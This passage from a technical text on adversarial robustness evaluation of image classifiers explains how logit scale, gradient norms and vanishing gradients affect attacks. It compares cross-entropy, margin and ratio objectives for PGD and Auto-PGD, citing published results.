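| Clean | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.105 | – | – |
| Perturbation A | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.661 | 1.555 | no |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.799 | 0.693 | yes |

A raises the loss more than twice as much as B, but the classifier still predicts the correct class under A. For this clean input, any rise below 0.588 guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, and any rise above 2.197 guarantees that it changes. The rises from A and B are both between these values, so neither guarantee applies.

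The gap widens with the number of classes. Robey and colleagues give the general case with two lists of class probabilities, in which the first class is the true one and ε is a small positive number (here not the budget):

- z_A = (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K)
- z_B = (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0, …, 0)

The prediction is right for z_A and wrong for z_B. The cross-entropy of z_A is −ln(1/K + ε), which grows without limit as K grows and ε shrinks, while that of z_B stays near 0.693. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.0001, the losses are 6.81 and 0.69, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the harmless perturbation, whose loss is almost ten times as high. Robey and colleagues also remark that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the classification error is zero. This is true only if the number of classes can grow, because the loss on a right prediction cannot exceed ln K.

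The two lists show which outcome has the higher loss, but they do not show that an attacker could reach both outcomes within one budget on any classifier. Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier where this is possible, with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has logits 1, 0 and 0. The Euclidean budget is 0.8. The perturbation that raises the cross-entropy most is (0, 0.8), which gives the logits 0.2, 0 and 0. It reduces the true class's lead over both wrong classes equally, but does not change the predicted class. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has the same length and gives logits of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class. Its loss is nevertheless lower, at 0.920 compared with 0.970 for the first perturbation.

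In this classifier, the loss depends on how much both wrong classes gain on the true class, but only one of them has to overtake it to change the predicted class. The difference in loss is small here, and the example doesn't show how often this choice arises in trained networks.

### The scale of the logits

Suppose a perturbation moves the logits of a two-class classifier from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and the first class is correct. The loss goes from ln(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.313 to ln(1 + exp(1)) = 1.313, a rise of exactly 1. With all the logits multiplied by 10, the same perturbation would move them from (20, 10) to (10, 20) and raise the loss by 10. With the original logits divided by 1,000, it would raise the loss by 0.001. In all three cases, the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

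Multiplying every logit by one positive number is known as temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also work out what it does to the mean cross-entropy over a set of labelled inputs. If β is the multiplier, the slope of the mean loss with respect to β is

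(observed mean cross-entropy − mean cross-entropy expected from the model's own probabilities) / β

An overconfident classifier has a higher loss than its own probabilities imply, so the slope is positive and shrinking the logits lowers the loss. If the classifier makes at least one mistake on the set, a single value of β gives the lowest loss. If it makes none, the loss falls toward zero as β grows.

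A successful attack produces many confident mistakes, so the slope is usually positive on attacked inputs. As β approaches 0, every probability approaches 1/K and the loss approaches ln K on both clean and perturbed inputs, so the rise in loss approaches 0. A developer could therefore make the measured harm nearly zero by lowering β, without preventing any of the changes in predicted class.

Routine calibration can also change the scale of the loss. Developers often fit a temperature to held-out data after training to improve calibration, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this lowers the cross-entropy. The same perturbations will then produce different rises in loss before and after calibration. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly warn that rescaling all of a network's weights by a constant leaves its decisions unchanged but changes the cross-entropy and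 the damage measured with it.

### Growth after the class has changed

The loss keeps rising after a perturbation crosses the decision boundary. Perturbation B leaves a probability of 0.45 on the true class, and a stronger perturbation in the same direction might leave 0.0001. The loss would then rise by 9.1, thirteen times as much as under B, though both perturbations produce the same wrong label. Inputs that the classifier already got wrong also add to the total rise in loss. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6, though with ten classes the prediction was already wrong at 0.01.

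If a system acts only on labels, this further rise in loss means no further harm. It matters more if a person checks the low-confidence predictions, because they might catch a wrong prediction made at a confidence of 0.55 but would never see one made at 0.9999.

Le Roux (2016), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, describes a drawback of this growth during training. Suppose a classifier samples its answer from its predicted probabilities, so that its expected error on an input is 1 − p_y. A small increase in p_y lowers the expected error by the same amount whatever the value of p_y. It lowers the cross-entropy by 1/p_y times as much, which is a factor of 2 at p_y = 0.5 and a factor of 1,000 at p_y = 0.001. Inputs far on the wrong side of the boundary therefore have a large influence on training with cross-entropy. Le Roux argues that this wastes capacity that could have been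 used to correct inputs close to the boundary.

### Averages that a few inputs dominate

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few inputs can determine its mean. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.90 on each of 100 inputs. One attack raises the loss by 20 on two inputs and does not change it on the other 98. A second attack raises the loss by 0.9 on 40 inputs. On each of those, it moves probability to a single wrong class until the true class has 0.37 and the wrong class has 0.63. The first attack raises the mean loss more, by 0.40 compared with 0.36, although it changes the predicted class on only 2 inputs and the second attack changes it on 40.

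| Attack | Class changes | Mean loss rise | Median loss rise | Mean rise with each loss capped at ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Second | 40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The mean rise in loss is slightly larger for the first attack, although the second causes twenty times as many mistakes. The median does not help, because each attack leaves more than half of the inputs unchanged. Capping each loss at ln K works better. Every prediction with a loss above ln K is wrong, so the cap discards no information about whether a prediction is correct, but it discards differences in confidence among those wrong predictions.

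Even without an attack, cross-entropy gives confident mistakes far more weight than confident right answers. When a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and when it gives the true class 0.01, the loss is 4.6. One confident mistake therefore adds as much loss as 458 equally confident right answers. *Learning from few examples* (2022) uses this asymmetry to explain why, for a network trained to classify a person's sex from retinal images, the loss on held-out images rose during most epochs while accuracy kept improving. Growing confidence in wrong answers added more loss than the new right answers removed.

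Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, report a larger divergence, in which the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over a long training run while the held-out error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their theory explains why this can happen. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on a loss such as cross-entropy never reaches a minimum. The direction of the weights converges, but their length keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. Later training therefore mostly scales up the logits, which increases the loss on any held-out input that is still misclassified.

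Training also changes how much accuracy falls for a given rise in loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and compared the average rise in loss under attack with the drop in accuracy. The two were closely related, but the relation late in training differed from the relation at the epochs with the lowest test loss. A given rise in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of mistakes, even for one architecture and one set of images.

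### Estimating the rise from the gradient

An evaluator can use g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, to estimate the worst loss rise without running an attack. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under a max-norm budget ε, each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. The sum is largest when each moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope, and it then equals ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. This is the perturbation that the fast gradient sign method uses. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean norm. In general,

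largest loss rise ≈ ε × (dual norm of the input gradient)

where the dual norm of Lp is Lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.01, the estimate is 0.07 in the max norm and 0.05 in the Euclidean norm.

For cross-entropy, the gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

g = Σ p_k × (gradient of z_k − gradient of z_y)

Each wrong class contributes to the slope in proportion to its probability. In the earlier example, a perturbation of strength t moved the cat photograph's logits to 2 − 2t for cat, 1 + 2t for dog and 0 for fox. Relative to the cat logit, the dog logit rises at a rate of 4 and the fox logit at a rate of 2, so the slope at t = 0 is 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 2 = 1.16. At t = 0.05, this slope predicts a rise in loss of 0.058, and the actual rise is 0.062. At the class boundary, where t = 0.25, it predicts 0.29, and the actual rise is 0.39. When the logits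 are linear in the input, as they are here, the slope never overestimates the rise, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an error in the same direction for deep networks, which are not linear. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the gradients at the clean inputs were on average half as large as those at nearby points, so the actual rise in loss was about twice the estimate.

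### Tests of the gradient norm

If a large gradient means a large rise in loss, it might also mean more class changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of one architecture. They trained some with a penalty on the size of the gradient and others on perturbed images, each at several strengths. They attacked the networks with PGD, using a max-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and plotted the share of images whose predicted class changed against the average gradient norm.

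The points for most training methods fell close to a single curve. The team repeated the test on ten of the networks with single-step and iterative attacks in both norms, and with DeepFool, an attack that seeks a small class-changing perturbation. For every attack, the share of inputs whose predicted class changed rose almost linearly with the gradient norm. The choice of attack affected the height of the line much more than its shape.

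The estimate may also explain why large images are so easy to attack. At the start of training, each coordinate of a typical network's gradient has a size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all d coordinates, so it grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which multiplies d by up to 64 and √d by up to 8. In the trained networks, the gradient norm still grew linearly with √d and vulnerability increased, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

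These results link a property of the loss to the number of class changes, but only under favourable conditions. The main test used one architecture, one image dataset and a very small perturbation budget. The relation cannot hold for classifiers in general, because multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant changes its gradient norm without affecting which perturbations change the predicted class.

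In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made a newer comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a max-norm budget of 4/255. Swin-B in the table is a vision transformer.

| Model | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean L1 norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
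| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.96% | 56.82 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.16% | 37.42 |

The gradient norms of the robust models differ from those of the others by a factor of 50 to 100. The norm can't rank the two standard models by robustness, since both have a robust accuracy of zero. For the robust Swin-B, the average norm was 10.96 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 75.90 on images where it succeeded, so the norm also helped to predict which images the attack would succeed on.

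Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B to have small gradients. They added a penalty proportional to the first-order estimate, which is the budget times the gradient's L1 norm, and computed it only on clean images. The model kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. This is better evidence than any correlation could give that shrinking the loss gradient can prevent class changes. The penalty also worked on a ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions, but it gave little robustness to one with ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at zero.

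A small gradient is a much less reliable sign of safety in a model not trained for robustness. Ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25% of the images with the standard ResNet-50, about 25 out of 10,000. The average gradient norm on those images was 0.030, hundreds of times smaller than on the images that the robust Swin-B withstood. The first-order estimate would rate them the safest images in the comparison, yet AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The likely cause is that the classifier was almost certain of its answers, which makes every p_k in the gradient formula tiny and gives a search that climbs the cross-entropy almost no slope to follow.

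## Searching by raising cross-entropy

The gradient norm estimates how far the loss could rise within a budget. An attack follows the gradient to find a perturbation that produces such a rise. The most common attacks all raise the cross-entropy, but differ in how many steps they take and how they set the length of each step.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the max-norm budget is 0.1, it returns the perturbation (0.1, −0.1). This perturbation would raise the loss the most if the slopes stayed the same throughout the budget, but in a deep network they change. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that a single step with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units in a small network trained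 on CIFAR-10, so the slopes at the clean image no longer applied to much of the network.

PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the step as

x ← Proj(x + α · g)

Here α is the step size, g is the direction of length 1 in which the loss rises fastest, and Proj moves the input back within the budget. With a max-norm budget, g is the sign of the gradient and Proj clips each coordinate of the perturbation. With a Euclidean budget, g is the gradient divided by its length, and Proj shortens any perturbation that is too long.

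With the same gradient and budget and a step size of 0.04, the perturbation moves to (0.04, −0.04) and then (0.08, −0.08). If the slopes keep their signs, the third step reaches (0.12, −0.12), which Proj clips to (0.1, −0.1), the same result as the one-step attack. If the second slope has turned positive by then, the third step leads to (0.1, −0.04) instead. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several starts.

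The extra steps can make an attack much stronger. Using a budget of 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a wide ResNet that was 91.65% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 21.90%, and PGD reduced it to 0.02%. Using too few steps can also make a model look robust when it isn't. Against a five-step attack, a network trained with an excessive penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy, while one trained without the penalty kept 0.12%. With 100 steps, the penalised network also fell below 0.1%, so the penalty had only slowed the attack.

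### Auto-PGD and its step-halving rule

A fixed step size is hard to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps do not give better results. Their remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. It also adds momentum by making each move 75% the new step and 25% a repeat of the previous move.

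Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early periods are long enough to explore and the later ones are short. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

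Under the 75% rule, the attack halves the step size after the first period if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. After halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, with every attack maximizing cross-entropy under a max-norm budget. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the objective had a much larger effect, with average accuracy falling to 48.53% when Auto-PGD maximized a ratio loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

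With a fixed step size, ordinary PGD may return to a point it has already visited and then repeat the same loop. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a version that stops when it detects such a loop. On newer architectures, this version matched or outperformed Auto-PGD as an attack, giving similar or lower robust accuracy with substantially less computation.

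### Testing the class at every step

A search raises cross-entropy because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Checking the predicted class takes almost no extra computation, since computing the loss at a point also produces the logits. An attack should therefore check the class at every step and record any wrong prediction, as the procedure of Gowal and colleagues does.

Auto-PGD's rule for selecting the best point cannot replace this test. It keeps the input with the highest loss, so on the cat photograph it would keep perturbation A and discard B, even though B succeeds.

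*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) uses both a standard version of PGD and a stricter one. The stricter version runs 40 steps from each of five random starts and counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right at all 200 points.

The loss that an attack reaches is a poor substitute for this test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss during 20-step PGD attacks on two models adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The curves were nearly identical, ending at means of 0.388 and 0.440, although the models' robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed substantially.

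### What the gradient adds together

The gradient of the cross-entropy, as used earlier to estimate the loss rise, is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

g = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

Each term points in the direction that most quickly raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the true class's logit contributes −(1 − p_y)∇z_y.

An error requires only one wrong class to score higher than the true class. The gradient divides its weight among all the wrong classes, so the search may raise several of their scores a little and none of them enough. The gradient can also vanish when the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, because the total weight, 1 − p_y, is then close to 0.

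### A right prediction at the highest loss

Maximizing cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes an error, as in the linear classifier of Robey and colleagues with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. Within a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the perturbation with the highest loss, (0, 0.8), leaves the prediction correct, although another perturbation makes it wrong.

The weighted sum shows how a search ends up at (0, 0.8). At the clean input, (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The second class gains fastest on the first in the direction (−1, 1), and the third class in the direction (1, 1). Hence

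g = 0.212 × (−1, 1) + 0.212 × (1, 1) = (0, 0.424)

The horizontal components cancel, so PGD from the clean input moves straight up to (0, 0.8). The model classifies every point on this path correctly, so checking the predicted class at each step would not find a misclassification.

More steps or a better step-size rule would not help either, because (0, 0.8) is the true maximum of the loss. A perturbation can change the prediction once the budget exceeds 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the prediction at the loss maximum stays correct until the budget reaches 1. At every budget between these values, even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss the perturbations that change the prediction, and the input would wrongly appear robust. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values mean a strictly stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations of defences had used inconsistent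 losses.

About 5% of the points within the budget are already misclassified, so an attack that starts at a uniformly random point in the budget has about a 5% chance of starting on one of them. The search then climbs away from that point towards (0, 0.8), so the attack must test the class at every step, because testing only the final point would miss the success.

The result also depends on the norm. With a max-norm budget of 0.6, each coordinate can change by up to 0.6 regardless of the other, and the loss is highest at the corners (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), where the prediction is wrong. The fast gradient sign method still fails, because the horizontal slope of the loss is 0 at the clean input and the method's single step goes to (0, 0.6). PGD from a random start succeeds, because a small shift to either side breaks the tie between the two wrong classes and the sign step then moves the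 input into a corner.

### Vanishing gradients

PGD with a max-norm budget uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one if the computer calculates it accurately. With 32-bit numbers, it often can't. In a two-class model, the computed p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The term for the true class, −1 + p_y, then becomes 0, and the gradient no longer directs the search to lower the true class's logit. At a margin of about 104, the rival's probability also rounds to 0, which leaves the search with no direction.

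A model can reach such margins without being robust, since multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes no prediction. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy with a max-norm budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. At the original scale, almost every coordinate of the gradient was 0 and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

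Their comparison of step sizes shows the same failure. The model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD, all using the unscaled cross-entropy, each reduced it to exactly 78.94%, which suggests that the step size made no difference because there was no gradient to follow. AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not use cross-entropy, reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

Searching by raising cross-entropy can fail even with an unlimited budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read ballots. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, so robust accuracy should be 0. But an iterative attack with momentum that raised the cross-entropy left one ResNet-20 with 16% robust accuracy.

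Carlini and Wagner had seen vanishing gradients in defensive distillation, a defence that makes the softmax saturate, and Lee and Chandrakasan also found them in networks that were not designed to resist attack. Many of the images on which the one-step attack failed had a loss below 0.00000001. As remedies, Lee and Chandrakasan tried dividing the logits by a constant and aiming the attack at a particular wrong class. Aiming at the second most likely class generally worked best.

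The gradient formula explains why aiming at a wrong class works. To move towards class t, the search lowers −ln p_t instead of raising −ln p_y. When p_y is close to 1, the gradient of −ln p_y is almost zero, but the negative gradient of −ln p_t is approximately ∇(z_t − z_y), with a weight of about 1.

Lee and Chandrakasan applied this remedy to the images that had survived the ordinary attacks. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary attacks as many random starts as the combined procedure. These are some of their results with a max-norm budget of 4/255.

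| Network and images | Clean accuracy | One step, before and after | PGD, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 84.75% | 19.50%, 10.79% | 2.55%, 1.68% |
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 87.09% | 28.66%, 9.93% | 6.26%, 0.10% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 50.32% | 11.32%, 7.44% | 7.94%, 4.10% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 57.24% | 19.78%, 3.36% | 2.02%, 0.40% |

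The remedy matters most for the one-step attack, which uses only one gradient. PGD had already broken these networks, so the remedy would rarely have changed the conclusion about whether a model was robust, but it could still change a comparison between models. All the networks in the table were trained without a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty to the small CIFAR-10 network roughly halved the drop for the one-step attack, from 8.71 to 4.48 points, probably because smaller weights give smaller logits.

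### No single scale suits every model

Dividing the logits restores a vanished gradient and changes how the gradient distributes its weight among the wrong classes. The table shows both effects for the clean cat photograph, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| Logits multiplied by | Total weight, 1 − p_y | Dog's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.335 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |
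| 1,000 | 0 after rounding | none |

Small logits spread the weight almost evenly over the wrong classes, which makes misalignment worse. As the logits grow, nearly all the weight moves to the class most likely to overtake the correct one, but if they grow too large, the total weight rounds to 0. The best logit scale for an attack is therefore in between and depends on the model.

Hitaj and colleagues tested GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to training images near a class boundary. The trained model's logits were too small, so they multiplied them by 10 while searching for perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 0.031.

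| Training | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD with logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT looked like the most robust of the three methods in the ordinary test, but its robust accuracy fell by about ten points when the scale changed. For the other two methods, the original scale gave the strongest attack. If we take the lower accuracy for each model, GAIRAT has the lowest robust accuracy of the three. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 200 would not have revealed this, since GAIRAT's accuracy hardly changed with more steps.

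Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to the return of a stronger gradient. But the sign step ignores the gradient's strength, so it is more likely that the larger logits concentrated the weight on the rival class. Either way, an evaluator who had learned from the Atzmon model to divide logits would have scaled GAIRAT's logits in the wrong direction. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also found that accuracy under PGD changes markedly as the logits are scaled by factors from a thousandth to a thousand.

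A defender can exploit this dependence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive number, which leaves every predicted class the same but misleads an attacker who can see only the scores. An attacker who has the model's weights could remove the multiplier.

### Rescaling at every step

An attack can choose a new scale for each input at each step instead of using one scale per model. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for choosing these scales from an analysis of rounding errors.

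They sort the logits from highest to lowest, z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on, and multiply them all by c. While the prediction is still right, z₍₁₎ belongs to the true class and z₍₂₎ to the rival. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

c(1 − p₍₁₎) ∇(z₍₂₎ − z₍₁₎) + c(1 − p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) ∇(z₍₃₎ − z₍₂₎) + …

where the probabilities are those after scaling. The first term contains the direction that an untargeted attack needs, in which the rival gains on the true class. Yu and colleagues assume that the rounding error in this term has a fixed maximum size, so its relative error is smallest when c(1 − p₍₁₎) is largest. A tiny c makes this product small directly, and a huge c makes it small by pushing p₍₁₎ towards 1.

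They write c as t divided by the gap between the top two logits. An earlier loss, MIFPE, fixes t at 1. Their new loss, T-MIFPE, uses the value t* that maximises c(1 − p₍₁₎), recalculated before every step. Separate formulas cover targeted attacks and inputs the model already misclassifies.

With two classes, t* maximises t/(1 + exp(t)). It is about 1.28 for any pair of logits, so after rescaling the true class always has a probability of about 0.78. For the cat photograph, with three classes, t* is about 1.14. The maximised quantity is 0.338 at t* and 0.335 at t = 1, so the exact optimum is hardly better than MIFPE's choice of t = 1.

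Yu and colleagues tested each loss with 100 steps of PGD on 30 models. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. YOPO and MMA are adversarial training methods. The last column shows the results for AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio loss | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
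| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| Atzmon model, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| YOPO, CIFAR-10 | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

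T-MIFPE beat plain cross-entropy on all 30 models and often came within half a point of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. It improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points, as we would expect from the cat photograph. The margin did slightly better than T-MIFPE on the Atzmon model, and GAMA-PGD, a guided version of PGD, did better on both ImageNet models and two of the three CIFAR-100 models. On the MMA model, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by over seven points more than T-MIFPE did.

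Yu and colleagues attribute the gains over cross-entropy to smaller rounding errors. This explanation fits the Atzmon model, where the gradient had vanished. It is less convincing for the other models, where plain cross-entropy already worked fairly well and rescaling gained only a few points. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which could explain the smaller gains without any rounding error. Running plain cross-entropy with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two explanations.

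### Where cross-entropy is still a good objective

With two classes, misalignment cannot occur because only one wrong class can receive the weight. The cross-entropy gradient is p_k ∇(z_k − z_y), which has the same signs as the gradient that lowers the margin. PGD with sign steps therefore makes the same attack under both objectives unless p_k rounds to 0. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) confirmed this on a quantum support vector machine. Both objectives reduced its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, to 0.033, while a distance-based objective reduced it only to 0.501.

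With more classes, plain cross-entropy often does slightly better than the alternatives. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it was stronger than both the margin and the ratio loss on 12 of the 30 models, though its lead over the margin loss was never more than a point. In Croce and Hein's results for 24 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, Auto-PGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with the untargeted ratio loss on 11 models, including a well-known adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues (44.56% accuracy against 46.03%). But the largest advantage for cross-entropy was 2.2 points, while the largest for the ratio loss was 85, on a model with 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.49% under the ratio loss. An evaluator who can use only one objective therefore risks much more by choosing cross-entropy.

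Randomised defences give a stronger reason to use cross-entropy. They make the classifier random, so the same input can get different predictions on different runs. A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary may fail on the next run, so it helps to keep lowering the true class's probability after the first error, as cross-entropy does. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, averaging 20 gradients at each step where the randomness mattered. Cross-entropy reduced accuracy more than the ratio loss did in all nine, by margins from 0.6 points (48.81% against 49.37%) to more than five (7.19% against 12.63%).

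This advantage may not extend to every randomised defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11.3% with an attack that replaced cross-entropy with a margin-based hinge loss. The new attack also used more steps and more gradients per step, so the result does not show how much the change of loss contributed.

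The evidence is less clear for models with discontinuous outputs. One defence keeps only the largest few activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump. Croce and Hein warn that the ratio loss may do badly on such models, but their results on this defence give no reason to prefer cross-entropy. With five restarts, Auto-PGD left the defence with 32.38% accuracy using cross-entropy and 31.27% using the ratio loss. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images with more queries and restarts.

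## Searching with objectives tied to the class boundary

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can end at an input the model still classifies correctly. Other objectives change sign exactly where the prediction changes from right to wrong, so an attack that pushes one below zero has caused an error.

### Margins, ratios and logit differences

The simplest of these objectives is to lower the margin m, which is the true class's logit z_y minus the highest wrong logit. The gradient of m depends only on these two logits, so each step favors the wrong class that is closest to overtaking the true one. Because the margin does not use the softmax, it also avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when a classifier is very confident.

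The ratio loss mentioned earlier is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) of Croce and Hein. With z₍₁₎ for the highest logit, z₍₂₎ for the second highest and so on, it is

DLR = m / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

It has the same sign as the margin, and it lies between 0 and 1 when the prediction is correct. It needs at least three classes.

A search can also aim at one wrong class t and lower the logit difference z_y − z_t. If this becomes negative, the prediction is wrong, although the predicted class may be some class other than t. If it stays positive, only class t has failed to overtake, so the attacker has to repeat the search for the other wrong classes. Croce and Hein give a scaled version of this objective too:

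targeted DLR = (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator includes the fourth logit to keep the ratio from becoming constant. With the ordinary DLR denominator, the ratio would stay at 1 whenever the true class ranked first and t ranked third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

The table gives these objectives for a photograph of a cat whose logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for fox and −1 for owl.

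| Objective | Original logits | 5 added to every logit | Every logit multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.000045 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DLR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit difference, target fox | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Targeted DLR, target fox | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neither change to the logits affects the predicted class, but only the two ratios stay the same under both. The margin depends on scale, though this matters less than it appears to from the table, because multiplying the margin by 10 doesn't change the direction of a sign step. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could still cause gradient masking.

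For the three-class cat photograph used earlier, the DLR is 0.5 on the clean image, 1.0 after perturbation A and −0.04 after perturbation B, so B is more harmful by this measure, as it is by the margin. But A reduces the margin and raises the DLR, because it increases the second and third logits, dog and fox, and closes the gap between them. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour points where the rival's logit equals the true class's and the third logit is much lower.

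### Seven objectives on handwritten digits

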